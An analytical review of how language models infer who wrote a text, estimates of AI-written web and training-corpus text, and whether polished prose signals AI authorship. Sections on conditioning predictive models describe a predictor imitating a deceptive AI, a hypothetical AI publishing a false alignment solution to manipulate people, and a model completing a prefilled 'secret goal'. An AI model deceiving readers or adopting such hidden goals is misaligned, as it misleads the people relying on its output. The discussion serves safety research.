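# AI-written text in web corpora and polished prose as a sign of AI authorship

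## Why a text predictor guesses who wrote a text

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing, mostly from the web. Since late 2022, AI systems have written or edited a growing share of web text, and their prose tends to contain fewer errors than most human prose. A model trained to predict this mixture may therefore learn to treat clean writing as a sign of an AI author. That would be a problem for AI safety proposals that use language models to predict what capable people would write, because these proposals fail if the model predicts what an AI would write instead.

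### From the next word to the author

Pre-training, the first phase of building a language model, uses a training corpus, the filtered collection of text that the developers have assembled. The model receives the beginning of a document, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the corpus. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that this teaches the model so much because continuing a worked solution of 347 × 28 requires the method of multiplication, and continuing a forum thread requires some picture of the people arguing in it, including their aims and habits of style.

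An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Truesight*, calls the writer's identity the strongest predictor of the next words. That is probably too strong for most words, which grammar and subject matter largely settle. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, has an example that shows where the author starts to count. Take a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Grammar and general knowledge go a long way towards the next word. But if that word turns out to be "sentient", predicting the rest requires an estimate of what else a person with this opinion would believe. In symbols, with $a$ standing for a possible kind of author:

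$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{next} \mid a, \text{text})$$

The first factor is a guess about who is writing, which becomes more precise as the text goes on. The second is a prediction of what that writer would put next. A model need not compute this sum explicitly, but wherever authors differ, its predictions will be worse if they deviate from the sum's result.

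Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia simple enough that the results could be checked. It has three types of author. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, and no article is labeled. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict their text. A simple classifier then identified the author's type 98% of the time from the network's internal state partway through an article.

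Real authors are messier, and Andreas conceded that the models of 2022 inferred them unevenly. Models have since become much better at this. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one text at a time, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous, never-public peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. These models were finished assistants answering a direct question, so the result shows that the information is available to them, but not how much they use it in ordinary next-word prediction. Still, the ability seems to come from pre-training. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it had rated as well known to it, and of almost none by authors it had rated as unknown.

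Date and venue are hidden facts of the same sort. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) note in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers normally remove a document's source, author and timestamp before training, so the model has only the words to infer them from. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) present evidence that models infer a date anyway. They tested this with verb tense, giving models the fragment "In [year] there" and looking for the year at which "is" and "will" became more likely than "was". Across 13 models that had only been pre-trained, this implied present was, on average, within about ten months of the date at which the training data ended.

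Telling a model where a text was published helps it predict the text. When Fan and colleagues put each page's web address before its text during training, prediction error was lower from the start. On benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt, the model did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion. Labels for topic and educational quality brought no such gain. This may be because a model can already infer topic and quality from the text, while the address adds information the text leaves uncertain. Leaving out metadata may also force a model to learn to infer what it would have been told. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained without metadata were better at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short excerpt than models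 trained with it.

### Conditioning on what a page shows

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) bases a safety proposal on this picture. It proposes using a language model as a predictor, which estimates what text would appear in a given situation rather than pursuing goals of its own. People would steer the predictor by conditioning it, which means using text, metadata or further training to fix part of the situation and having the model predict the rest. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forum post on the same approach, describes the result as a draw from the possible worlds that fit the condition, weighted by how likely each was to begin with.

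Small changes in the condition can have large effects. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend). The model continued with an essay explaining that no single solution exists, which is what a page with that title would most likely have contained. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, a research group in the field, the model produced text that claimed to present a full solution but did not contain one. The new condition had selected for documents that claim to solve the problem, and at best a small part of those contain real solutions.

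Hubinger and colleagues compare the collection of training data to a camera. Events in the world lead people to write things, some of the writing reaches the web, and some of that survives filtering into the corpus. A predictor learns what this camera records, so one can only condition it on observations. For example, one can condition on a camera image of a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, because a thief might have put a picture in front of the lens.

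Dates work this way too. Someone who wants writing from 2015 can supply a page with "2015" at the top, and the predictor then has to account for how such a page might have arisen. Most pages with that date are from that year, but others are later copies, mistakes, fiction or forgeries, and a few are prompts written to get text out of a model. A date in a metadata field is better evidence than a date in the running text, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it is still an observation, which someone could have faked or mislabelled. Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing the stated date from the inferred one. When van Adrichem and colleagues specified a year in the prompt, models gave that year as the current one in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses moved to match in only 1.7%.

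It is unclear how well the predictor view fits actual models. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives, including that a model is a loose collection of rules of thumb or an agent with concealed aims. Today's assistants have also had post-training, in which developers reinforce the responses they prefer. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, which the underlying predictor continues to simulate. They have considerable evidence for this but are unsure how complete the account is. Tests on base models, which have had only pre-training, are therefore the most direct way to check whether a text predictor guesses who wrote a text.

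### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues want a predictor to produce excellent work, such as safety research well beyond today's. They would condition it on a situation in which such work exists and let it fill in the contents. But either a human or an AI might have written that work. If an AI is the more probable author, the output is a guess at what that AI would write. If that AI is also misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), the output may be a guess at something written to mislead its readers. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a complete solution to alignment that appears within a year. Honest human success in that time is so unlikely that a deceptive AI publishing a false solution to manipulate people could be the more likely explanation.

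Hubinger and colleagues argue that a predictor's imitation of a malign superintelligence can be unsafe to act on even if the predictor has only modest ability. If a human researcher sincerely tried to write what a malign superintelligence would write, they point out, nobody should act on the result, even though the researcher is only human. The corpus doesn't have to contain any text by a malign AI, because descriptions of one are enough to work from. Marks and colleagues report a case that looks like this on a small scale. They started a response from Claude Opus 4 with a half-finished thought about its secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, a stock motive from stories about AI takeover that its post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the pre-training data and found that more text about malign AI led to a more malign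 assistant, and more text about benign AI to a more benign one.

The argument assumes that human authors are safer to predict than AI authors, which is disputed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that many of the human characters a model can imitate would, in an AI's position, deceive people to protect themselves. Hubinger and colleagues expect even unusual human authors to be fairly safe. They also acknowledge a circularity. Predicting AI authors does little harm if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist, but is very dangerous if they are likely to exist, so careless conditioning is safe only in worlds that would be safe anyway.

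They give two reasons to expect the problem to grow. More AIs will be writing on the web, so any given article is more likely to have come from one. As AIs improve, the strength of an output will also become evidence that an AI produced it. In chess, for example, an exceptionally strong game in 1990 almost had to come from exceptional human players. Because the population of possible players has changed, a sufficiently strong game in 2022 almost certainly came from a machine, even if its moves were identical to those of the 1990 game.

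Both reasons fit into the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds of an AI author, given a feature = odds before seeing the feature × likelihood ratio

The odds on the right come from the base rate, the share of texts in the group that are AI-written. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the feature occurs in AI-written texts than in human ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one text in ten is AI-written and that a feature is three times as common in AI-written texts. Seeing the feature raises the odds that a text is AI-written from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If the base rate is three in ten instead, the same feature gives odds of 9:7, or 56%, so the text is more likely to be by an AI than by a human.

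That crossing point is the human boundary, past which a predictor assigns a higher probability to an AI having written the requested output than to a human having written it. The boundary can lie well below the limit of human ability. For example, a grandmaster could play many of the chess games that an observer in 2022 would attribute to a machine. As AI text spreads and AI systems improve, the boundary moves towards easier requests. Requests on the human side of it are not necessarily safe, since the probability of an AI author can still be 40% there. Hubinger and colleagues note that if each independent sample has probability *p* of coming from a predicted deceptive AI, the first such sample should be expected after about 1/*p* draws. Their proposed remedies include asking about the past and requesting only what a human would be likely to produce.

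### Polish is a different signal from good ideas

A piece of writing has both ideas and prose, whereas a chess game has only its moves. Desai and colleagues define the ideas as what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and the organization. The prose is the wording used to express them. Polish is one aspect of the prose, namely how correct and smooth it is in spelling, grammar, punctuation and flow. Polished prose can lack interesting ideas, and a new proof can be clumsily written.

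The chess example is about the quality of ideas, and the argument needs adjusting for polish. Engines play games that no human could, so the likelihood ratio has no upper limit for strong enough play. Clean prose is different because any competent copy editor can produce it. If a fifth of human texts in some setting are clean, then clean prose can be at most five times as common among AI texts there, which is the ratio if all of the AI texts are clean. The ratio must be close to one in a newspaper with careful editors, and it could be large on a casual forum. Polish is weaker evidence than superhuman ideas, but it may make up for this by appearing in more AI texts, since nearly every request to a predictor is for clean text and only a few are for superhuman ideas.

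Polished prose can also come from an AI that made only small changes. AI-written text is text whose wording mostly came from a language model, while AI-edited text began as a person's draft that a model then corrected or reworded. A predictor that treats clean prose as a sign of AI might be inferring only that an AI edited a person's work, whereas the fear about misaligned authors is about where the ideas come from.

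The claim that polish pushes a predictor towards AI authors is a chain of four steps:

1. AI text is common in the data on which developers train predictors.
2. That text is cleaner than the human text around it.
3. Predictors learn the link between cleanness and AI authorship.
4. The link changes what they predict, so that a clean opening shifts the continuation towards what an AI would write.

Counting and comparing texts can settle the first two, at least in principle. The others need separate experiments on models, because a model's internal state can contain a fact that has no influence on its output. In the toy encyclopedia, Andreas tested both whether the network's internal state contained the author's type and whether it affected the output. The author's type could be recovered from the state, and when Andreas set the state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced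 A-type propositions 89% of the time.

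## How much of the web is AI-written

Four research teams have estimated how much web text AI systems write or edit, and their main estimates range from 10% to 50%. Each team took pages from a public archive and ran them through one or more detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote or edited a text. Three used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a new snapshot of publicly accessible pages about once a month. Developers build many training corpora from Common Crawl, so its contents affect what a predictor learns.

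*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 24% of pages across all languages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covered only English pages. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of those collected in July 2026, and on 35% of pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive and classified about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The highest figure, about 50% of new English articles, comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite.

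| Study | Sample | Text examined | Detector and rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, 2019 to August 2026 | Main text, at least 500 characters | Open Pangram on all pages, Binoculars on pages with English; corrected for detector errors | 23.6% of pages in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, 2021 to July 2026 | All body text | Open Pangram, a score of at least 0.2 out of 1; raw flags | 10% of pages in July 2026; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
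| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived from August 2022 to May 2025, one per site, from a target of 10,000 addresses a month | Longest paragraph, at least 100 words | Pangram v3, AI-generated or AI-assisted; raw flags | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles dated January 2020 to March 2026 | Whole article, at least 100 words | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, article primarily AI; raw flags | 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026 |

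All four teams used detectors from one company, Pangram, so a flaw in Pangram's approach could affect every row of the table. The best check on this comes from Graphite, which found a similar trend with each of its three detectors, two of them from other companies.

### What each study counts

Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages. A snapshot of the web includes many pages written before AI tools were common, so AI's share of all pages is lower than its share of new ones. The 10% and 35% from Bestvater and colleagues show how large this effect can be within one snapshot. However, only 10% to 15% of the pages had a publication date, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset. If the dated pages were typical, pages from after ChatGPT's release would make up only about 29% of the English snapshot (10 divided by 35). Dated pages probably include more articles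 and blog posts than undated ones, so the 35% may be too high for new pages in general.

Pew Research Center notes that its 35% is in line with the 35% from Dolezal and colleagues. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pew's figure covers pages dated from December 2022 to July 2026, while the other covers pages first archived around the first half of 2025.

Sampling differences help explain the gap between 35% of new sites and 50% of new articles. Dolezal and colleagues took at most one page from each site, so a site that publishes thousands of AI articles counts once in their sample but can count many times in Graphite's. Graphite also accepted only articles and listicles, which are cheap to produce with AI, whereas Dolezal and colleagues accepted any page with a long enough English paragraph. Finally, a page can first appear in an archive long after it was published, so some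 of the "new" pages in the Internet Archive sample may be old human writing, which would lower the AI share.

The studies also define AI text differently. Graphite counted an article only if it was primarily AI-written, while the other three teams also counted pages that AI had edited or assisted with. Graphite's stricter rule seems to have done little to lower its figure, because the detectors rarely reported a mixture. Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9% of Graphite's articles, and GPTZero labeled 6.4% as mixed. Graphite didn't test how well the detectors handle an AI draft that a person has reworked.

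Other evidence suggests that detectors handle mixtures of human and AI writing poorly. Visokay and colleagues ran several detectors on a benchmark of 353 essays and scientific texts with known shares of AI-written words. The Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which AI had written less than a quarter of the text. A page counted as AI in these studies may therefore be mostly human-written, so none of the headline figures can be read as an estimate of AI-written text alone.

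### Detector errors

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI. Pages from before ChatGPT's release are good for measuring this rate because language models had written very little of the web by then, so nearly every flag must be a mistake. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram, the free version of Pangram's detector, flagged about 1% of such pages. Graphite measured rates between 1.4% and 1.8% for its three detectors on 15,700 articles from before the release.

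Visokay and colleagues found much higher false-positive rates for some kinds of page. They set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. To check that the flagged pages were not early AI text, they ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

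Detectors also miss AI text. The share of AI texts that a detector does flag is its sensitivity. If $p$ is the true share of AI pages, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{share flagged} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

The 10% figure from Bestvater and colleagues can be corrected for detector errors. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully AI-written English texts in a standard benchmark. With that detection rate and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives (10 − 1) / (72 − 1), or about 13%. The correction is small because the missed pages and the false positives partly cancel out.

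Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation. They took false positive rates from pages collected before 2022, separately for each language group, text length, type of domain and level of link popularity, and sensitivities from labeled benchmarks. They then used a statistical model to estimate the error rates and the true share together, allowing each error rate to shift once after 2021. They weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the archive. The estimated share for August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%.

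That interval is probably too narrow, partly because there are no recent web pages known to be human-written on which to check the false positive rate. If a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2024, AI may have written more of them, or the detector may be wrongly flagging more human-written pages (for example, because people have picked up AI phrasing). To separate these explanations, the model assumes that error rates changed only once. When Visokay and colleagues instead let the false positive rate drift gradually in a pilot on part of the data, the estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not tell from the pilot which assumption was right. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in all the full versions of the model that kept the single shift and let the AI share vary over time.

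The 24% estimate depends almost entirely on one detector, Open Pangram, because the second, Binoculars, offers limited support. Binoculars uses a different method, measuring how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. It caught 34% to 73% of the AI texts in various benchmarks, but flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram had flagged in recent snapshots. Under the model, this gap arises because Binoculars misses most AI text on the web. That is plausible, since Binoculars does badly on text that people and AI wrote together, but the same gap would appear if many of Open Pangram's flags were wrong.

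### The gap between 10% and 24%

Bestvater and colleagues estimate that 10% of English pages are AI-written, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English pages and 24% for all languages. The English estimates differ by more than a factor of three, although both studies used the same open detector and sampled the same archive a month apart. Even at the recent rate of growth, the extra month accounts for less than one percentage point of the difference.

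A large part of the gap comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words. This rule excluded login screens, menus and very short pages, leaving 58% of the pages in the archive. Bestvater and colleagues ran the detector on the body text of every page they sampled. If 58% of English pages also met the 500-character minimum, and the detector flagged none of the excluded pages, then 32.8% of the longer pages would be about 19% of all pages.

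Visokay and colleagues also removed navigation and other boilerplate before running the detector, while Bestvater and colleagues left it in. A long human-written menu could pull the score of an otherwise AI-written page below the threshold. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages if they kept the boilerplate and dropped the length rule. They write that this range "brackets" the Pew result, but that result is 10%, which is below the range. The remaining difference of 3 to 9 percentage points is unexplained.

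Different thresholds may explain some of the remaining difference. Bestvater and colleagues chose a score of 0.2 because it brought Open Pangram's results close to those of Pangram's commercial model, while Visokay and colleagues chose their threshold using benchmark texts. On English pages from before ChatGPT, the first team's setup flagged about 1% and the second team's flagged 4.5%. The second figure is higher partly because Visokay and colleagues sampled heavily from well-linked sites, where Open Pangram makes more mistakes. But their setup may also be more sensitive to light editing, which would raise their estimate for recent pages. Running both procedures on the same pages would show how much this matters, and neither team has published such a test.

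Correcting the Pew figure for errors doesn't close the gap. The corrected figure of about 13%, given above, only reaches the bottom of a range that describes raw flags. For the true share of all English pages to be 19%, the detector would have had to miss about half of the AI pages in the Pew sample, which is possible given the boilerplate. Pew Research Center compared the open detector with the commercial one on 62,370 pages, and they agreed on 96% of them. That figure overstates how well the detectors match, because most pages are human-written on any estimate and two detectors will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.61 out of a possible 1. The overall shares were also close partly because the 0.2 threshold was set to make them match.

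The difference between the two studies is large enough to change whether a predictor should consider a text's author more likely human or AI. At a base rate of 10%, a feature three times as common in AI text implies a 25% chance of an AI author, as in the earlier example. At 33%, the chance is about 60%. The lower rate fits the whole archive better, while the higher rate better fits substantial passages of English prose, which are closer to what people would usually ask a predictor for.

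### New articles and the stock of old pages

The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. According to Graphite, AI's share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest because AI articles do poorly in search results. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* took this plateau as a sign that the feared takeover had not happened. Visokay and colleagues, however, found that growth is speeding up. AI's share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

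These findings are compatible up to a point, because Graphite measures the articles published in each quarter while Visokay and colleagues measure everything in a snapshot, old and new. If half of all new pages are AI-written and the existing stock is mostly human, the AI share of the stock will keep rising for years. Suppose that each year a fraction $r$ of the pages disappears at random and new pages take their place. If $n$ is the AI share of the new pages and $S$ the AI share of the stock, then

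$$S_{\text{next year}} = (1-r)\,S + r\,n$$

and the increase over the year is $r(n - S)$. The table below assumes that a fifth of the pages turn over each year. For the first two years, the AI share of new pages is the midpoint between Graphite's figures for the start and end of the year, with a starting value of zero. After that it is 50%.

| Year after ChatGPT's release | AI share of new pages | AI share of all pages at year's end | Increase in points |
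|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 3.6% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 42% | 11.3% | 7.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 19.0% | 7.7 |
| 4 | 50% | 25.2% | 6.2 |

The stock grows by an average of 5.6 points a year in the first two years and 7.0 in the last two, even though the share among new pages has stopped rising by then, because the first period includes months when hardly anyone was publishing AI text. The final level of 25% is near the measured 24%, but this is weak confirmation because the turnover rate is a guess. With a turnover of 10% the stock would end at 14%, and with 30% at 34%. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month to an archive of over 300 billion, but these numbers don't measure how quickly newer writing replaces the pages within a snapshot.

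Growth accelerated more in the data than in the example. It rose by about three quarters between the two periods in the data, compared with a quarter in the example, where it also slows in the fourth year because new AI pages increasingly replace older AI pages. The mismatch is clearer for English, which is the fairer comparison since Graphite's articles are all in English. With a turnover of 30%, the example gives a level of 34%, close to the measured 32.8%, but growth of 8.2 points a year and then 8.6, whereas Visokay and colleagues measured 6.7 and then 10.8.

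Something else must have changed. Graphite's plateau applies only to articles, so AI may still be spreading among other new pages, such as product descriptions and the sites of small businesses. Site owners may also be using AI to rewrite old pages, which would add AI text to the web without adding pages. Light editing with AI may be growing too, which Visokay and colleagues would count and Graphite mostly would not. Some of the acceleration may also be an artifact. In the pilot with a drifting false positive rate, the late rise disappeared and the AI share fell towards the end.

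The Pew sample offers some evidence that the acceleration is real. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 3.8% of English .com pages in the first half of 2024, 5.5% a year later and 9.4% in the 2026 snapshots, so the latest yearly increase was more than twice the previous one. They also found that dashes and stock phrases typical of AI had become more common since 2023. But the page percentages come from the same detector that Visokay and colleagues used, so both studies' estimates would be wrong if its false positive rate has been rising.

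### Base rates by venue

An average for the whole web is the wrong base rate for most individual texts, because AI text is much more common in some places than in others. Visokay and colleagues break down their August 2026 estimate in several ways:

| Kind of page | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
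| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Best-linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |

The ranking of domains is one of the more reliable findings. Bestvater and colleagues report much lower rates but the same order, with about 9% for .com, 4.6% for .org, and 1% for .edu and .gov. In both studies, the rate for .com pages is about twice that for .org pages. The differences persist when Visokay and colleagues adjust for language, text length and links, with estimated rates of 26.4% for .com and 7.5% for .gov.

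The difference between languages is less certain. Open Pangram detected only 36% of the benchmark's non-English AI texts, which came from models from around 2023. More than half of the sampled non-English pages are in languages that no test set covered. The estimate for pages with no English ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% across reasonable versions of the model, and the estimate for English pages was much higher in every version.

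A site's link popularity depends on how many other sites link to it and how well-linked those sites are. The best-linked group consists of about 900 sites, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The least-linked sites are personal pages and those of local organizations and small businesses, such as a Louisville dog-walking service. The two least-linked groups hold 70.5% of pages and account for about 79% of the growth in AI text since 2021. A corpus that favors well-linked sites would therefore contain less AI text than a random sample of the web, although AI text now makes up more than 10% of even the best-linked group.

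Professional editing doesn't keep AI text out of newspapers entirely. Russell and colleagues (cited by Visokay and colleagues) audited 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025 and detected AI use in about 9% of them, mostly in small local outlets.

The share of AI text in search results may differ from the share in random pages. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) searched Bing for 2,000 titles of how-to articles and classified 9.96% of the 10,232 resulting sites as dominated by AI text, compared with 4.30% of 10,479 random sites from Common Crawl. Some of that difference is due to age, because the random sites came from archives going back to 2020. Graphite, by contrast, found that AI articles largely do not appear in Google. The two studies used different search engines, and one counted whole sites while the other counted single articles,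 so they don't settle whether search makes AI text more or less visible.

These differences can outweigh the evidence from the prose itself. In the earlier example of a feature that is three times as common in AI text, the estimates of Visokay and colleagues imply that a page with the feature has a 16% chance of having an AI author if it is on a .gov site and a 56% chance if it is on a .com site. A predictor that recognizes the venue should therefore assign different probabilities of AI authorship to the same clean paragraph. The real gap between venues could be larger or smaller, because the likelihood ratio also varies with how carefully people edit.

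These studies provide the least evidence about casual writing, where clean prose would be the strongest sign of AI. Common Crawl misses pages behind logins and sites that block its crawler, which excludes much of social media. The 500-character minimum removes most individual posts, comments and reviews, and when many comments share a page, the detector gives one score to the whole page. Visokay and colleagues state that their estimates do not apply to social platforms.

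## How much AI-written text reaches training corpora

Developers discard most of what Common Crawl collects before they train a model on it, so the AI-written share of a training corpus can differ from that of the web. Few of them publish the details. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* that very little is known about the training data of even downloadable models like Llama 3 and Mixtral. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open corpora, especially FineWeb, which Penedo's team at the AI company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

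### From crawl to corpus

The *FineWeb* report describes how Hugging Face filtered its web data. The team extracted the text of each page, leaving out menus and other boilerplate, then applied basic filters, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies cut this to 20 trillion, and filtering out badly formatted pages cut it to 15 trillion.

Extraction and basic filtering probably raise the share of AI-written text, because they remove login screens and near-empty pages, which contain hardly any AI prose. Visokay and colleagues excluded similar pages, so their 24% estimate is a better starting point for a corpus than Pew Research Center's 10%.

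Deduplication could raise or lower the share of AI-written text. FineWeb's method compares the five-word sequences in documents and is designed to catch pairs that are at least 75% similar. This removes text that many sites have copied, such as press releases. Two AI articles on the same subject probably share few five-word sequences, so both would stay.

The way FineWeb handles repeated snapshots lowers its share of AI-written text. Hugging Face first tried deduplicating all the snapshots together, starting with the newest and removing from each older one any text that had already appeared. The oldest snapshots lost more than 90% of their text. For one snapshot the team examined, a model trained on the surviving text performed worse than one trained on the removed text. The team therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately. As a result, a page that stayed online from 2013 to 2024 can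 appear in FineWeb dozens of times, while an AI article from early 2024 can appear only once or twice. Most of the snapshots also predate ChatGPT, so the AI share of the whole corpus must be well below that of its newest snapshot.

Developers mix web text with code, academic papers and other sources. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives the web's share of the initial training mixture as 77% for OLMo 3, 80% for SmolLM3 and 93% for Marin, all openly documented models. The share is much lower in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), where English web text makes up 35% of the training tokens and web text in other languages 5%. If 24% of web text were AI-written, that AI-written text would account for 22% of Marin's tokens but less than 10% of Beam's. However, adding code to a corpus doesn't change how much of its ordinary prose is AI-written,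 and the prose is the relevant part for guessing who wrote an essay.

### AI text in FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC

The most direct evidence that AI text survives this process comes from Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They ran Desklib's AI-text detector on two filtered corpora. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb that Hugging Face selected for educational value, with snapshots from 2013 to 2025. Nemotron-CC is an NVIDIA corpus that runs to 2024. In both, the average estimated probability of AI authorship was flat until ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. Thomas et al. excluded the part of Nemotron-CC that NVIDIA generated with models, so the rise comes from text collected on the web.

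The flat scores before 2022 make it less likely that the detector was reacting to something other than AI-written text. Thomas and colleagues found that documents had been getting longer and easier to compress since 2013, and that the mix of subjects had also been changing. If the detector were sensitive to such trends, its scores should have drifted before 2022. But an average detector score that hasn't been corrected for errors can't be read as the share of documents that are AI-written.

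A cruder measure shows the same pattern. Thomas and colleagues counted four phrases associated with AI text: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note" and "rich tapestry". They took these from Hugging Face's earlier analysis of FineWeb, which also included "intertwined", "certainly!" and "dive into". In that analysis, the phrases' combined frequency stayed roughly constant until a snapshot from spring 2023 and then rose steeply. Hugging Face warned that people also use these phrases and that much ChatGPT text contains none of them, so the counts can show a change over time but not how much of the text is AI-written.

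Unlike the other phrases, "as a large language model" is one that chatbots use to describe themselves. Pages with unedited chatbot replies containing it therefore give a predictor some examples of AI prose with the author identified.

Thomas and colleagues also found that the filters' average quality scores barely changed from year to year in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another open corpus. They concluded that changes in filtering could not explain the trends in the text. But the stable averages are little evidence of how the filters treat AI prose, because FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that scored above a threshold, which limits how far their average can move, and DCLM's data end in 2022. In Nemotron-CC, which sorts pages into quality tiers, the mix of tiers changed materially only in the last two years, when AI text was spreading. AI text may have caused that shift, but other changes in the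 crawl could have caused it too.

Developers may have little incentive to keep AI-written text out of training corpora. Hugging Face trained 192 small models, two on each web snapshot, and models trained on some of the most recent snapshots performed well. The team could not tell whether AI-written text had helped, but it did not seem to drastically harm performance, at least in small training runs.

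### Whether quality filters favor AI prose

Many developers now choose web pages with a classifier, a small model that scores each page. They train it to tell a reference set of good text from ordinary web text, then keep the pages that look most like the reference set, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes. The reference set can itself be AI-written. DCLM trained its classifier with model-generated instruction data as good examples and raw web pages as bad ones, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DCLM's classifier with a second one whose good examples include synthetic text, and the good examples in *MiniCPM4* (2025) include textbook-style passages written by a language model. A classifier trained on such examples could easily learn to give AI phrasing higher scores.

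To filter FineWeb into FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Llama 3 score about 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the scores. Keeping only pages with a score of at least 3 removed 92% of FineWeb.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. Three classifiers scored both versions, and all gave the rewritten pages a higher average. The average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 with the two NVIDIA classifiers.

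Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of pages reached the threshold of 3 only after rewriting. If FineWeb-Edu's classifier normally passes about 8% of pages and rewriting gets another 6% through, the pass rate rises by three quarters, to about 14%. If all AI text on the web had this advantage over human text, an AI share of 24% before filtering would become about 36% afterwards.

The experiment can't separate AI wording from Wikipedia style, because a model wrote every page in that style. Scores for Wikipedia-style rewrites by human editors would show which of the two matters. AI rewriting also may not always help, since a summary of a Hugging Face study, *synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators*, reports that pages rewritten into certain other formats scored lower for quality than the originals.

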